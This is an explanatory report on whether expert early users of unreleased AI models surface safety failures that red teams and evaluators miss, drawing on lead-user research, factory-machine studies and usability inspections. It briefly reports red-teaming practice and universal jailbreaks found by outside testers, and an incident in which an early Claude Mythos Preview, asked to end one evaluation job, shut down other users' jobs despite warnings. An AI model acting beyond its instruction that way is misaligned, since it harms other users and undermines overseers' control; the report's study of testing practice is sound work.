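# Expert early users as a source of safety feedback before AI systems are broadly released

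## Expert early users, red teams and the stages of an AI release

Before an AI company releases a new model to the public, it usually lets some outsiders try it, such as security firms, academic specialists, government institutes, business customers or volunteers. Some attack the model to find its faults. Others use it for their own work, and those who bring specialist knowledge or advanced needs to that work are expert early users. Examples include a hospital pharmacist who tries an unreleased model on real prescriptions and a bank's security engineer who runs it on the bank's code.

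Companies want to hear from expert early users about what a product does well or badly. It is less clear whether these reports also make the product safer, which depends on whether the users find failures that the company's own testers miss and whether the company acts on them. Eric von Hippel's theory of lead users, people who have a need before most of the market does, gives one reason to think they might find such failures. But a company's own testers have advantages that no early user can match. They know how the company trained the model, can switch off its safeguards (the training, filters and access rules that stop harmful use or behaviour), and have far more computing power. A developer usually describes its testing in a system card, a published report that also covers the model's risks and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company spent over 700,000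 GPU hours on automated searches for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards.

### The groups that see a model first

The internal red team is made up of company staff whose job is to make a system fail before others do. The name comes from military exercises. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations, the red team represented the Soviet Union, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025).

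External red teamers are outsiders whom a company recruits to probe a system for failures. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists individual specialists, academic groups and commercial testing firms among them. OpenAI staff generally choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model is likely to do. The external red teamers then narrow or widen that list. Many of them are experts in medicine, law or biology, so they differ from expert early users in their assignment rather than their expertise.

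Third-party evaluators are outside bodies that test models with their own methods. METR (2026), for example, started an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on its own suite of software tasks. Definitions of "third party" differ in how much independence they require. OpenAI uses the term for organisations that sign its non-disclosure agreements and may take payment from it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, classes contracted testers as second parties and reserves "third-party" for independent ones.

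Ordinary users also take part, usually through A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and compares the results with those of the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company uses these tests to collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. The company learns from the totals, without needing any user to explain anything.

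The companies' labels can mislead. The "expert testers" in that account are OpenAI employees who spend time talking to each new model before launch. OpenAI's call for applications to *Early access for safety testing*, which closed in January 2025, asked safety researchers to build evaluations and demonstrate dangerous capabilities. The task of those admitted was closer to an evaluator's than to a user's.

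### Breaking, measuring and using

A red teamer tries to make the model fail, while an evaluator follows a method to measure it. An early user tries to get something done with the model and finds failures in the process.

In a pilot study of chatbot applications, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) compared similar tasks in model testing, red teaming and field testing. One application planned meals. In model testing, NIST sent it a fixed list of prompts, such as a request for a hamburger recipe suitable for a coeliac patient. In red teaming, people tried to make it produce recipes with allergens or other forbidden ingredients, or withhold food information it should have given. In field testing, people asked it to plan a meal around their own diets. Afterwards, red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, while field testers reported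 whether the advice had conflicted with their dietary needs and how likely they were to cook the meal.

NIST published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

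Each method gave the worst score for one application. A developer who relied on red teaming alone would have thought the meal planner about as risky as the television guide, and would not have known how badly the meal planner did on a plain list of prompts. The field-test result for the television guide needs careful interpretation because it averages the users' own ratings, 5.00, with a score of 3.58 from people who annotated the conversations afterwards. Those annotators gave the red-team sessions a slightly worse 3.75. The users felt that more had gone wrong in the field test than the annotators could see. None of these tasks needed professional knowledge, so the pilot helps compare using a system with attacking it but provides almost no evidence about the value of experts.

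Expert early users can catch errors that other kinds of testing miss. Suppose the pharmacist asks an unreleased model to turn a discharge prescription into a weekly timetable. The patient takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, which is a weekly dose that can be fatal if taken daily. The model lists the drug under all seven days, and the pharmacist sees the error at once. A red teamer working on medicine would more likely have asked the model for a lethal dose and noted that it refused. An evaluator with five hundred pharmacology questions might have found that the model correctly answered how often patients take methotrexate. A member of the public in an A/B test might have given the same timetable a thumbs-up because they liked the layout.

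The failure occurs in an ordinary task that nobody thought of as a test. Majumdar and colleagues make the general point that people often behave differently in production than developers assumed, and that this exposes edge cases. Red teams have an advantage too, because the pharmacist is very unlikely to find a jailbreak that takes a specialist days of deliberate work, and may not recognise a security flaw even when it appears on the screen.

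Some exercises fall between these types. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of biology experts who tried their own scenarios from start to finish, then scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI calls this expert probing and distinguishes it from red teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards. It resembles early use because the experts brought scenarios from their own field, but they were answering OpenAI's question about weapons risk. They also used a "helpful-only" version of the model that complies with any request, so they would not have seen the refusals that a working biologist sees.

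### The order of a release

A release usually passes through internal use, outside testing, a limited preview for selected customers or partners, general release and then monitoring. The stages often overlap. For example, four private red-teaming organisations got access to GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026, and tested it for more than a month. Later in June, OpenAI opened a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. By July 9, the date of the system card, the models were broadly available, and OpenAI was still testing them.

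A company can also stop before general release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, staff reviewed the model for 24 hours before deploying it in the company's agentic tools, where a model acts on a computer by itself. Wide internal use began on February 24, 2026. In April, Anthropic gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work and decided against general release.

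Timing matters because testers at different stages may see different models. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing an early snapshot without safeguards can reveal a new capability while there is still time to plan for it. But the finding may be obsolete by launch, since the company will have added safeguards or improved the model. Testing the released product avoids this problem, but the company then learns about failures after the public has encountered them. A limited preview is a compromise, in which people do real work with a nearly final model while the company can still change it or hold it back.

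Real work seems to bring out failures that tests do not. Anthropic found that its 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview, which appeared only when employees used the model under monitoring. In one incident, a researcher asked an early version to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down every other user's similar jobs too, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic says the review missed such behaviour because its automated tests could not imitate very long working sessions well, the worst behaviour was rare, and a small group of testers could not supply the variety of settings in daily use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience at OpenAI with a model for long-running tasks.

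These are some of the better-documented cases in which use revealed more than testing did, and in both the users were company employees. Anthropic also ran a small pilot with outside partners, who reported no serious alignment incidents and raised no concerns that weren't already known internally. Because the pilot was small and the behaviour rare, this is weak evidence against the value of outside users. It remains unclear whether early users have an advantage because they are outsiders, because they are experts, or simply because they have real work to do. If real work is what matters, a company could rely on its own staff, at least for software engineering, but it probably employs few people from fields such as pharmacy.

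### Noticing, reporting and acting

An early user's experience makes a system safer only if someone notices a failure, reports it in a form the company can use, and gets the company to change the system or the launch. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

Problems in an AI system's output can be hard to notice, even when the subject is familiar. In the NIST pilot, annotators read finished conversations about recipes, travel and television plots, and judged whether an application had broken its rules about what to reveal and what to withhold. Before NIST calibrated their judgements, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of the 741 cases where they reached that question. Ahmad and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow, because people will need more knowledge to judge the output of more capable models. This is the best argument for involving experts, because the methotrexate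 timetable looks fine to anyone who does not know the drug.

The pharmacist may then simply correct the timetable and carry on. Reporting faults is usually a small part of an early user's job, or no part of it, while a red teamer's work is meant to produce a report. OpenAI's red teamers usually document their findings in a set format, which can include the exact prompt and answer, the type of risk, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. Engineers can use these details to repeat the failure and turn it into an automatic test for later models. They can do very little with a message saying that "the medication table was wrong", even if the person who wrote it is a better judge of medicines than anyone at the company.

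The company must then decide whether the behaviour is a failure. Ahmad and colleagues call this sorting a key challenge, in which staff check whether an existing policy covers each example and, if none does, decide whether to write a new policy or change the behaviour they want from the model. If the company accepts the report, it can retrain the model, add a filter, restrict who gets access or delay the launch. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that companies track each issue, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has caused no new problem, and they call red teaming without these steps "performative".

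When OpenAI staff observed unwanted behaviour in the company's long-running model, the company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added monitoring before restoring limited use. In April 2025, however, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

A company may have considered the report even if it changes nothing. Majumdar and colleagues accept that organisations need not address every risk that red teamers identify. Outsiders can reasonably ask why a company chose not to act. In one instance, after outside assessors reviewed its tests of the gpt-oss models, OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the rest.

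### When a failure counts as missed

A failure counts as missed by insiders when it was present in a version they had tested and they had not recorded it before the outside report. Suppose the pharmacist reports the faulty timetable on a Tuesday. If the internal team logged the same fault a week earlier, the report only confirms it. If a new version introduced the fault on Monday, the team had no fair chance to find it. If the team knew about the fault and judged it tolerable, the company may have made a bad decision, but the team did not miss the fault.

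Even then, the staff might have found it in the weeks before launch. To find out, a company would have to give both groups the same version for the same length of time, keep them apart and compare their lists. A company's admission that its tests missed something is weaker evidence. It is still useful because companies have little reason to invent oversights, but they choose which ones to admit.

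Published records seldom contain enough detail to apply this standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reporting on outside audits as inconsistent between and within companies, and notes that developers' system cards often mention evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods. According to some analyses, the quality of reporting has fallen. Confidentiality is part of the reason. OpenAI reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. METR disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

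The GPT-5.6 card is more informative than most but still incomplete. OpenAI gives the number of private red-teaming organisations and their starting date, and states that it mitigated all their findings before launch. That account omits how many findings there were and how many OpenAI's staff already knew about. OpenAI's description of its work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, comes closer to showing that outside testers found problems its staff had missed. In every round of cybersecurity testing up to launch, the institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many different prohibited requests, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one the institute reported, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

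## Lead users in product development: circuit design, construction and 3M

Most of the evidence on what advanced users can tell a company comes from research on product development. In the 1970s Eric von Hippel, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, traced who had invented successful industrial products. *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products* (Urban and von Hippel, 1986) reports that users had developed 82% of the commercialised scientific instruments he studied and 63% of the innovations in equipment for making semiconductors and electronic subassemblies. Manufacturers then brought many such inventions to market.

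Von Hippel (1986) argued in *Lead Users* that most potential users of a very new product lack the experience to judge it, and that companies should look for the few who already have it.

### What makes someone a lead user

Von Hippel defines lead users as users who have a need months or years before most of the market does and who would benefit greatly from a solution. Their early need gives them experience of conditions that others have not yet met, and the expected benefit gives them a reason to work on the problem, so they may already have a rough solution or even a working prototype.

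Someone can meet one condition without the other. *Finding commercially attractive user innovations* (Franke, von Hippel and Schreier, 2005) compares the film studio Pixar with a hobbyist who makes animated films. Both may need better video editing than anyone sells, but Pixar would probably gain far more from it.

Typical users are less helpful because familiar things limit what they can imagine. *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) cites several psychological experiments as evidence. In one, Luchins taught people a complicated formula for measuring water with jars, and 81% of them kept using it on problems that a simpler formula would have solved, while nobody in the control group did. In another, Duncker gave people a problem they could solve only by bending a paper clip into a hook. People were much less likely to solve such problems if they had just seen the object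 in its ordinary use.

Customers in market research have the same difficulty. Before the Polaroid camera existed, people comparing cameras for a researcher would have talked about the features of existing cameras, which did not include instant development. In this theory, lead users are already familiar with what most people will encounter only in the future, though they are no more imaginative than anyone else. Von Hippel thinks typical users serve well enough in fields where products change slowly, such as steel and cars.

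Lead users, who need a product before anyone sells it, are easily confused with early adopters, who buy a new product before most people do. A bank that gets an unreleased AI model because it is a large customer is an early adopter. If its engineers had already built their own tool for finding flaws in code because nothing on sale was good enough, the bank would probably be a lead user as well. The groups overlap enough that Urban and von Hippel treated early adoption as one sign of a lead user, though not as sufficient evidence.

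### Sticky information

Questionnaires often fail to show a company what its users need because that information is "sticky", as von Hippel (1994) explains in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*. He defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Information can be sticky because skilled people may be unable to put what they know into words. Medical experts, for example, are generally unaware of the rules they follow to reach a diagnosis. It can also be sticky because there is too much to pass on, the recipient lacks the background to understand it, or the holder charges for it. Teece (1977) studied 26 international technology transfers and found that moving the know-how accounted for between 2% and 59% of total project costs, with an average of 19%.

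Von Hippel comes closest to discussing safety when he writes about aircraft. He says that designers would need a huge amount of information about the conditions of use to foresee every problem a new aeroplane might have in service, because they cannot know in advance which information will matter. He also quotes a scientist on the difficulty of copying a gravity-wave detector. The original builder might forget to mention that the technician always weighs down the glued parts with a copy of a physics journal, a detail that could be crucial.

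Sending a prototype to the user can be easier than bringing all the user's knowledge to the laboratory. The user tries it and reports what is wrong, and the manufacturer revises it, often several times. A limited preview of an AI model could work this way. The company cannot fully describe a hospital pharmacy to its engineers, but it can let a pharmacist use the model there and see what happens.

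### Software for designing circuit boards

Urban and von Hippel first tested the theory on software for designing printed circuit boards, which hold and connect a product's electronic components. Expert users identified denser boards, with more layers, narrower printed lines and smaller components, as one important trend. A denser board is cheaper, smaller and faster. The researchers then contacted about 178 qualified people from a professional association and a supplier's customer list, and 136 completed a screening questionnaire.

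The questions covered both parts of the definition. The researchers asked about board layers, line widths and a newer way of mounting components to find out who was ahead. To estimate who had most to gain, they asked whether the firm had built its own design system, how satisfied it was with commercial ones, when it had first used such software and how innovative it considered itself. They then used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar respondents, to separate 38 lead users from the other 98 people. The lead users' boards averaged 7.1 layers, against 4.0 for the rest.

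In the lead-user group, 87% said they had built their own system, compared with 1% of the others. The researchers had used that same answer to form the groups, and it was by far the strongest marker of membership, so the contrast is less impressive than it looks. More surprisingly, 23% of all respondents had built a system, although suppliers had told the researchers that this would be rare. One firm had spent more than 25 person-years building its system.

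The researchers next invited experts from five lead-user firms near MIT to specify the best system that current technology allowed. To exclude unrealistic ideas, the researchers accepted only features that at least one of the firms had already put into practice. The system the experts specified would handle boards of up to 20 layers, simulate their electrical, mechanical and thermal behaviour, and send designs directly to manufacturing machines.

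Urban and von Hippel mailed a second questionnaire to 173 users to see whether other people wanted the lead users' system, and got 71 usable replies. Respondents compared their present system with one-page descriptions of three others, all priced at $150,000. One of the three was a system for laying out curved boards, which few people needed. The researchers included it to identify respondents who would like anything that sounded new.

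| System | First choice | Average probability of purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Lead users' concept | 78.6% | 51.7% |
| Respondent's present system | 9.8% | not asked |
| System for curved boards | 6.5% | 26.0% |
| Best system on the market | 4.9% | 20.0% |

Respondents gave the lead users' concept a 37.7% chance of purchase even at $200,000. It was also the first choice of 80.5% of the ordinary users whom the researchers could classify.

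The study shows that five advanced firms could describe a system that many others wanted. It does not show that only lead users could have done this, because no group of ordinary users was given the same task. Nobody built or sold the system, and respondents judged a page of text. Von Hippel's later account of the study gives the number of evaluators as 173, but that is the number of questionnaires the researchers sent.

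### Pipe hangers and the search by referral

In *Developing New Product Concepts Via the Lead User Method*, Herstatt and von Hippel (1991) tried the method on a much simpler product, the pipe hangers sold by Hilti, a Liechtenstein construction equipment maker. Pipe hangers are assemblies of steel supports and clamps that fasten pipes to walls and ceilings.

They first asked specialists in pipe layout where the field was heading. They found them in universities, a professional organisation and municipal building departments, partly through recommendations. The specialists expected demand for hangers that needed no instructions, because installers' education was declining in many countries. They wanted interlocking fasteners, because safety standards were becoming stricter and installers could overlook some of the many screws and bolts. They also expected lighter materials that would not corrode,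 since steel hangers were heavy and sometimes dangerous to put up.

Hilti's sales divisions then supplied the names of 120 firms they thought bought pipe hangers. The researchers interviewed someone at 74 of them. At each firm they asked their first contact who knew most about pipe hangers, and in 64 cases the contact sent them to a fitter, someone who installs the hangers on site. The other ten interviewees were supervisors with long experience as fitters.

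The interviewers found 22 lead users, who agreed that the trends mattered, had technically interesting ideas about them and had built or modified hangers themselves. From these they chose 14 who could explain their ideas clearly and seemed to care about better hangers. Twelve accepted an invitation to a workshop. The two who declined had patented their own designs and were probably unwilling to reveal them, since participants had to agree that any ideas from the workshop would belong to Hilti. Hilti offered each participant about $150, but most turned it down.

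The 12 lead users worked with two layout specialists and five Hilti employees for three days. They split into small groups to work on parts such as the wall attachment and the clamp, and occasionally changed groups so that nobody became too attached to one idea. On the last day they judged the proposals for originality, feasibility and the number of problems each would solve, then combined the best into one design with informal engineering drawings.

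Hilti thought the design too valuable to show to a random sample of customers, so it chose 12 ordinary users with whom it had long, close relationships. Ten preferred the new hanger to those on the market, and nine said they would buy it and pay 20% more than for existing systems. These users may have wanted to please Hilti, so this is a weaker test than the circuit-board survey. But Hilti went on to make and sell the product, and the "Application" chapter of von Hippel's *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) reports that it became a major commercial success.

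The project took nine months and cost $51,000, against 16 months and $100,000 for an earlier Hilti project that staff considered similar. Herstatt and von Hippel call the comparison anecdotal. They attribute the savings mainly to having engineers, marketing staff and users work together, whereas Hilti normally passed a project from one department to the next. If they are right, some of the benefit came from direct contact between users and engineers, and Hilti might have gained it with less exceptional users.

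Asking each person to name someone more expert later became a separate method, called pyramiding. It assumes that people with a strong interest in a subject know who is better at it than they are. It can also lead to experts outside the industry, as in von Hippel's example of a car maker looking for better brakes. Racing teams had learned to pump the brakes manually to prevent skids, but aircraft engineers, who had to stop a much heavier machine from a higher speed, had already developed antilock brakes.

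In four experiments, *Pyramiding* (2009) compared such searches with interviewing everybody in a group. On average, the searchers found the most expert person after interviewing 28.4% of the group, and one of the top three after 15.9%. Stockstrom, Goduscheit and colleagues (2016) also found pyramiding more efficient than mass screening among 942 children in 42 school classes. These results show how much effort it takes to find experts, not how useful the experts are once found.

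### Forecast sales at 3M

The manufacturer 3M provided the best opportunity to compare lead-user projects with ordinary ones, and Lilien, Morrison and colleagues, including von Hippel, published the comparison in 2002. By May 2000, five 3M divisions had completed seven lead-user projects and funded five of the resulting product concepts. The same divisions were funding 42 concepts from conventional methods, such as focus groups with major customers and purchased market data.

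Each lead-user team had three or four members from marketing and technical departments. With help from 3M coaches, the teams identified trends, used pyramiding to find lead users inside and outside the target market, and combined what they learned into a product concept and a business plan. One team proposed tailoring surgical infection control to each patient's biological susceptibilities instead of treating all patients alike, as hospitals had been doing.

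The lead-user concepts were forecast to average $146 million in sales in their fifth year, compared with $18 million for the conventional concepts. They also had a higher expected market share (68% against 33%) and scored higher for novelty (9.6 out of 10 against 6.8). All five became the basis of major new product lines, while 41 of the 42 conventional concepts improved or extended existing lines. Expected profit margins were similar, at 22% for the lead-user concepts and 24% for the conventional ones. The lead-user concepts had a higher estimated probability of success (80% against 66%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

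These sales figures were 3M's own forecasts. The researchers knew this was a weakness, so they compared earlier forecasts with actual sales and reduced all the figures by 25%. But applying the same reduction to every project cannot correct for a difference between the groups. If staff were more optimistic about radically new products, which are harder to forecast, the reduced figures would still overstate the gap. Some of an eightfold difference would remain even if those forecasts were considerably too high, but the difference is based on only five concepts.

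3M had not assigned projects to methods at random. The researchers found no major differences in the teams' abilities, motivation or opportunities, and no sign that teams had done better simply because of the extra attention. But Yamashiro and Akimoto (2016), in *Reviewing the Usefulness of Lead User Method*, judged the study not reliable enough because its performance measures were fairly subjective and personal. They also noted that nobody seemed to have reviewed it thoroughly despite its many citations.

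### Later tests of the theory

Franke and colleagues studied kite surfers to find out which part of the definition of a lead user, if any, makes lead users useful. Kite surfers ride a board across the water, pulled by a large kite that sometimes lifts them many metres into the air. The researchers collected 456 questionnaires through online communities. To measure who was ahead of the trend, they asked about the difficulty of riders' tricks and the height and duration of their jumps. Six kite surfers who worked in the industry then rated the respondents' ideas for new equipment.

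Riders who expected to gain more from better equipment were more likely to have had an idea. Among riders with ideas, however, the estimated effect of expected gain on the idea's commercial attractiveness was almost exactly zero. Being ahead of the trend predicted both whether a rider had an idea and how attractive it was. This fits the original theory, which holds that people innovate because they expect to gain a lot, and that others later want the result because the innovators were ahead of the trend. A company that selected users only by how much they expected to gain would therefore get more ideas, but not necessarily better ones.

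Technical skill also made riders more likely to innovate, but it had little or no effect on how attractive their ideas were. The ratings were noisy, as the six judges agreed on which ideas were outstanding only a little better than chance. The researchers counted an idea as highly attractive if at least four judges nominated it.

Schweisfurth, in *Comparing internal and external lead users as sources of innovation*, studied whether a company could employ its own lead users, which bears on whether AI companies need outsiders or could rely on staff who use the model for real work. The study covered 864 employees and 239 users in the home appliance industry, who had produced 349 ideas. Employees who were lead users had better ideas than ordinary employees and ordinary users. Schweisfurth expected them to beat external lead users too, because they knew both the need and the technology, but the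 external lead users had better ideas. This is some evidence that outsiders offer something that staff do not, though it comes from household appliances and the comparison rests on only 66 ideas from users, including those who were not lead users.

Some scholars also doubt how far the theory extends. In *Users as innovators*, Trott, Van Der Duin and Hartmann cite Lüthje and Herstatt's view that empirical findings are scarce and that users did not develop the most radical innovations of the previous 35 years. The management scholar Clayton Christensen argued that customers mostly lead their suppliers to improve existing kinds of product. Von Hippel partly agrees, but replies that lead users are often not customers. Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web for use at the physics laboratory CERN and had no reason to consult the firms whose business it would disrupt. Von Hippel's reply defends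 the theory but makes it harder to apply to AI previews, since a company that gives early access mainly to its existing customers may not reach the lead users he describes.

### From unmet needs to hazards

These studies measured preferences, novelty, expert ratings and expected sales. None counted the hazards that lead users found or missed. Any conclusion about safety therefore depends on whether what makes lead users good at anticipating needs also makes them good at anticipating harm.

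Some of the reasons do apply to safety feedback. People who already work under conditions that others will face later will run into some of the problems first, and knowledge of a fault can be as hard to pass on as knowledge of a need. One of the kite surfers found that a standard device for releasing the kite was nearly impossible to operate under heavy load. After several close calls, including being knocked out, the rider built a more reliable one from steel. Less daring riders might not have encountered the problem for years.

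The Hilti project offers less support than it appears to, because layout specialists raised the safety concerns that helped to shape the design before the researchers had chosen any lead users. These concerns were stricter safety standards and the danger of heavy steel hangers. The fitters helped to solve a safety problem that others had pointed out. They may also have been poorly placed to notice it, because expert fitters are less likely to forget a bolt than the less educated installers the specialists worried about.

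People who gain a lot from a product may also put up with its faults. Another kite surfer described a type of leash as horrible but the only option for advanced riders, some of whom went without a leash. This surfer invented an alternative, but the others accepted the danger to keep doing their tricks. The circuit-board data contain a faint hint of the same tendency. Reliability and ease of maintenance, which the researchers combined into one factor, had no measurable influence on which system lead users preferred and a small influence on other users' preferences. With only 17 lead users in that analysis, the difference could easily be due to chance.

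In von Hippel's theory, lead users work on a problem because they will benefit from the solution. That incentive is weaker when the problem harms somebody else. A recruiter who saves hours with an AI model that sorts job applications may never learn that it rejects good candidates for bad reasons, and those candidates don't use the model themselves. The theory also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, because a person who wants help with a cyberattack has a need that the company does not intend to meet.

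Lead users can also solve a problem without telling the manufacturer. The firms that built their own circuit-design software were trying to get their work done, and their suppliers believed such projects were rare. An AI company could make the same mistake if its most capable early users write their own checks to catch a model's errors and the company takes their continued use as a sign that the model is working well.

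Von Hippel sees some improvements as better left to manufacturers. When users want more of a quality they can easily name, such as speed in a computer or sharpness in a medical image, the difficulty lies in the technology, which the manufacturer understands better. Resistance to jailbreaks seems to be such a quality, so early users probably have less to add about it than about faults that only someone in their line of work would recognise.

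## Which faults users and experts find: factory machines, inspections and beta tests

Research on lead users is mostly about what people will want. Other researchers have studied which faults appear only once a product is in use and who is most likely to notice them. They worked with factory machines, telephone menus and operating systems, and the faults they counted were more often inconvenient than dangerous.

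### Two new machines on the factory floor

Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, traced the problems that appeared after a large computer manufacturer installed two new machines in its own factories to help attach components to circuit boards. The process starts with a tiny dot of solder paste wherever a component's metal leg will touch the board. The first machine, the profiler, scanned the dots with a laser to check their position and size. The second, the component placer, was a robot arm with a camera that set the components down with their legs on the dots. An oven then melted the paste, fixing the components in place.

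Interviews identified 27 problems that had appeared after installation, were serious enough to repair and had a known cause. Users or developers had known about five of them beforehand but had not yet solved them. Neither had anticipated the other 22. For example, the component placer could not pick up parts with tilted heat sinks because its developers had not known such parts existed.

Another fault arose because the sample boards that a factory gave the developers were all green. The placer's camera had to locate metal patterns on the surface of each board, and the developers assumed, without thinking about it, that every board was green. The camera worked well in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory. Factory staff reported the failures, and the development engineers who came to investigate found that the camera could not distinguish the metal from the background on light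 yellow boards. The factory staff had known that boards varied in colour, but they had not mentioned it because they did not know that the developers would be interested, and the developers had not thought to ask.

Factory staff were the first to notice all 22 surprises, and they did not need to understand the causes. They typically reported that a machine stopped or performed badly under certain conditions, and left the developers to find out why. Von Hippel and Tyre call this "interference finding" and compare it with a way of flattening metal. An engineer inks a perfectly flat steel block, rubs the metal surface against it and grinds down the spots that pick up ink, without having to predict where they will be. Similarly, a machine and a factory are too complicated to compare on paper, but running the machine in the factory reveals a poor fit as a malfunction.

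The engineers also had to visit the factory to diagnose the yellow-board fault. A later paper on the same kind of equipment, *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997), argues that different settings contain different clues to the cause of a problem. An AI company's engineers may likewise have trouble explaining a failure in a hospital if they see only the prompt and the answer.

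These factory users worked for the same company as the developers, so the study cannot show whether outsiders have any further advantage. The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI have the same limitation.

### Why the designers did not foresee the faults

Von Hippel and Tyre knew the causes of the 22 faults, so they could work out what information would have prevented each one. They then asked where that information had been while the engineers were designing the machine.

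| Information that would have prevented the fault | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existed in the factory, but the designers did not know it | 5 | Some boards were yellow |
| The designers knew it but did not use it | 10 | Boards carry dots of solder paste |
| Arose later, when the machine's users learned or changed something | 5 | Operators needed to adjust positions very often |
| Arose later, when other staff changed something | 2 | Engineers made a film on the boards thinner |

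The first group does not fit the theory of sticky information very well. Interviewees said these facts would have been easy to pass on if anyone had realised they mattered. But a circuit board has many properties, such as size, weight and chemical composition, and most of them cause no trouble. Colour became relevant only when the engineers decided to use a camera, and yellow became a problem only because of the camera and lighting they chose. An AI company that interviews pharmacists about their work has the same difficulty knowing which facts will matter.

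The second group was the largest. The designers of the component placer knew about the solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in their laboratory tests because real solder would have meant complying with costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, components slipped sideways when the robot arm pressed them down, because the dots of paste were mound-shaped and firm enough to push a component aside if its legs landed on the slopes. The automated tests in Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos Preview had a similar weakness with very long working sessions.

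Better research beforehand would probably not have prevented the last seven faults, because the information did not exist yet. Everyone had expected operators to correct a component's position by typing in new coordinates. Once the placer was in use, operators had to make corrections very often and found retyping cumbersome. They discovered a quicker command several menu layers down that moved a component by a given amount, and they asked the developers to make it easier to reach.

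Engineers introduced the thinner film to solve a problem unrelated to the profiler. The film let more of the profiler's laser light pass through and reflect off metal inside the board, and the profiler's measurements suddenly became unreliable. Of these faults, this is perhaps the closest to what might happen with an AI model. A hospital could change the layout of its discharge forms, and the model could start to misread them without anyone connecting the two events.

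Most of the conflicts that existed at installation were found within a month. Requests based on what users had learned came later. If AI models follow the same pattern, a short preview would catch many of the faults present from the start but few of those that users recognize only with experience. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted at most a few weeks before general release.

The study does not include faults that developers caught in the laboratory, so it does not show what share of faults can be found only when the machines are in use. It also leaves out faults that nobody noticed. The machines' faults produced obvious symptoms, unlike the methotrexate error in the pharmacist's timetable.

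Von Hippel and Tyre acknowledge that developers can find such problems in ways other than use. Developers can search systematically for possible causes of failure, hire engineers who have seen similar products fail, or simulate the workplace more fully, as airlines do with flight simulators. All of this costs money, so they expect companies to do more of it when failures would be expensive, as in nuclear power plants. The same reasoning applies to AI previews. A pharmacist who checks every answer can discover a dangerous error safely, but if early users already rely on the model, a patient may be harmed before anyone finds the error.

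### Specialists, novices and people who know the work

The factory staff came across faults while doing something else. In a usability inspection, people examine a design to find faults that would confuse its users or slow them down. Researchers can give the same design to different people and compare the faults they find.

Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, did this with a telephone banking system. The evaluators read a printed dialogue in which a customer tries to transfer $1,000 between two accounts. The customer chooses the accounts, enters the amount in cents and confirms the transfer, and only then hears, "You do not have access to use this function." The customer had never authorised the bank to accept transfers by telephone.

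The evaluators were 31 computer science students with no formal knowledge of interface design, 19 usability specialists, and 14 usability specialists who also had experience with telephone voice systems. The last group knew about telephone systems rather than banking, so they were more like testers who specialise in chatbots than pharmacists who use them.

| Problem | Students | Usability specialists | Specialists who also knew telephone systems |
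|---|---|---|---|
| Average for all 16 problems | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| Error message comes far too late | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer must enter dollars as cents | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Menu gives the number before the option | 3% | 11% | 71% |
| System reads account numbers in pairs of digits | 6% | 47% | 79% |
| Error message does not suggest a solution | 6% | 11% | 21% |

The students did almost as well as the specialists on problems that anyone might recognise, such as having to enter $1,000 as 100,000 cents. Much of the difference between the two specialist groups came from five problems that matter mainly on the telephone. For example, a caller who hears a menu number before its option must remember the number while waiting to find out what it does, whereas the order hardly matters on a screen. Nielsen concludes that the telephone specialists did better because of their experience with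 telephone interfaces, and were not necessarily better usability specialists in general. If the same is true of AI, a pharmacist should have a large advantage in finding errors about medicines and little or none in finding the model's other faults.

Few people in any group pointed out that the error message offered no solution. Nielsen also looked at six systems together and found that missing elements were harder to spot in paper designs than in running software, probably because someone using the software gets stuck without the missing element, while someone reading a printed design can carry on reading. This comparison is only suggestive because the paper designs and the running systems were different products, but like the factory study, it favours use over inspection.

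Nielsen had no independent list of the banking system's problems. The 16 came from all the evaluations together, so a problem that nobody noticed could not count against any evaluator. Six of the 16 were not on Nielsen's own first list.

People who know the work but have no usability training tend to find fewer problems than usability experts do. Følstad, Anda and Sjøberg (2008), in *Usability Inspection*, compared 15 of these work-domain experts with 12 usability experts. Both kinds of expert worked through the software in groups, and the researchers compared their findings with the results of user tests. The work-domain experts produced equally valid findings but missed more of the problems. On average, two work-domain experts matched one usability expert.

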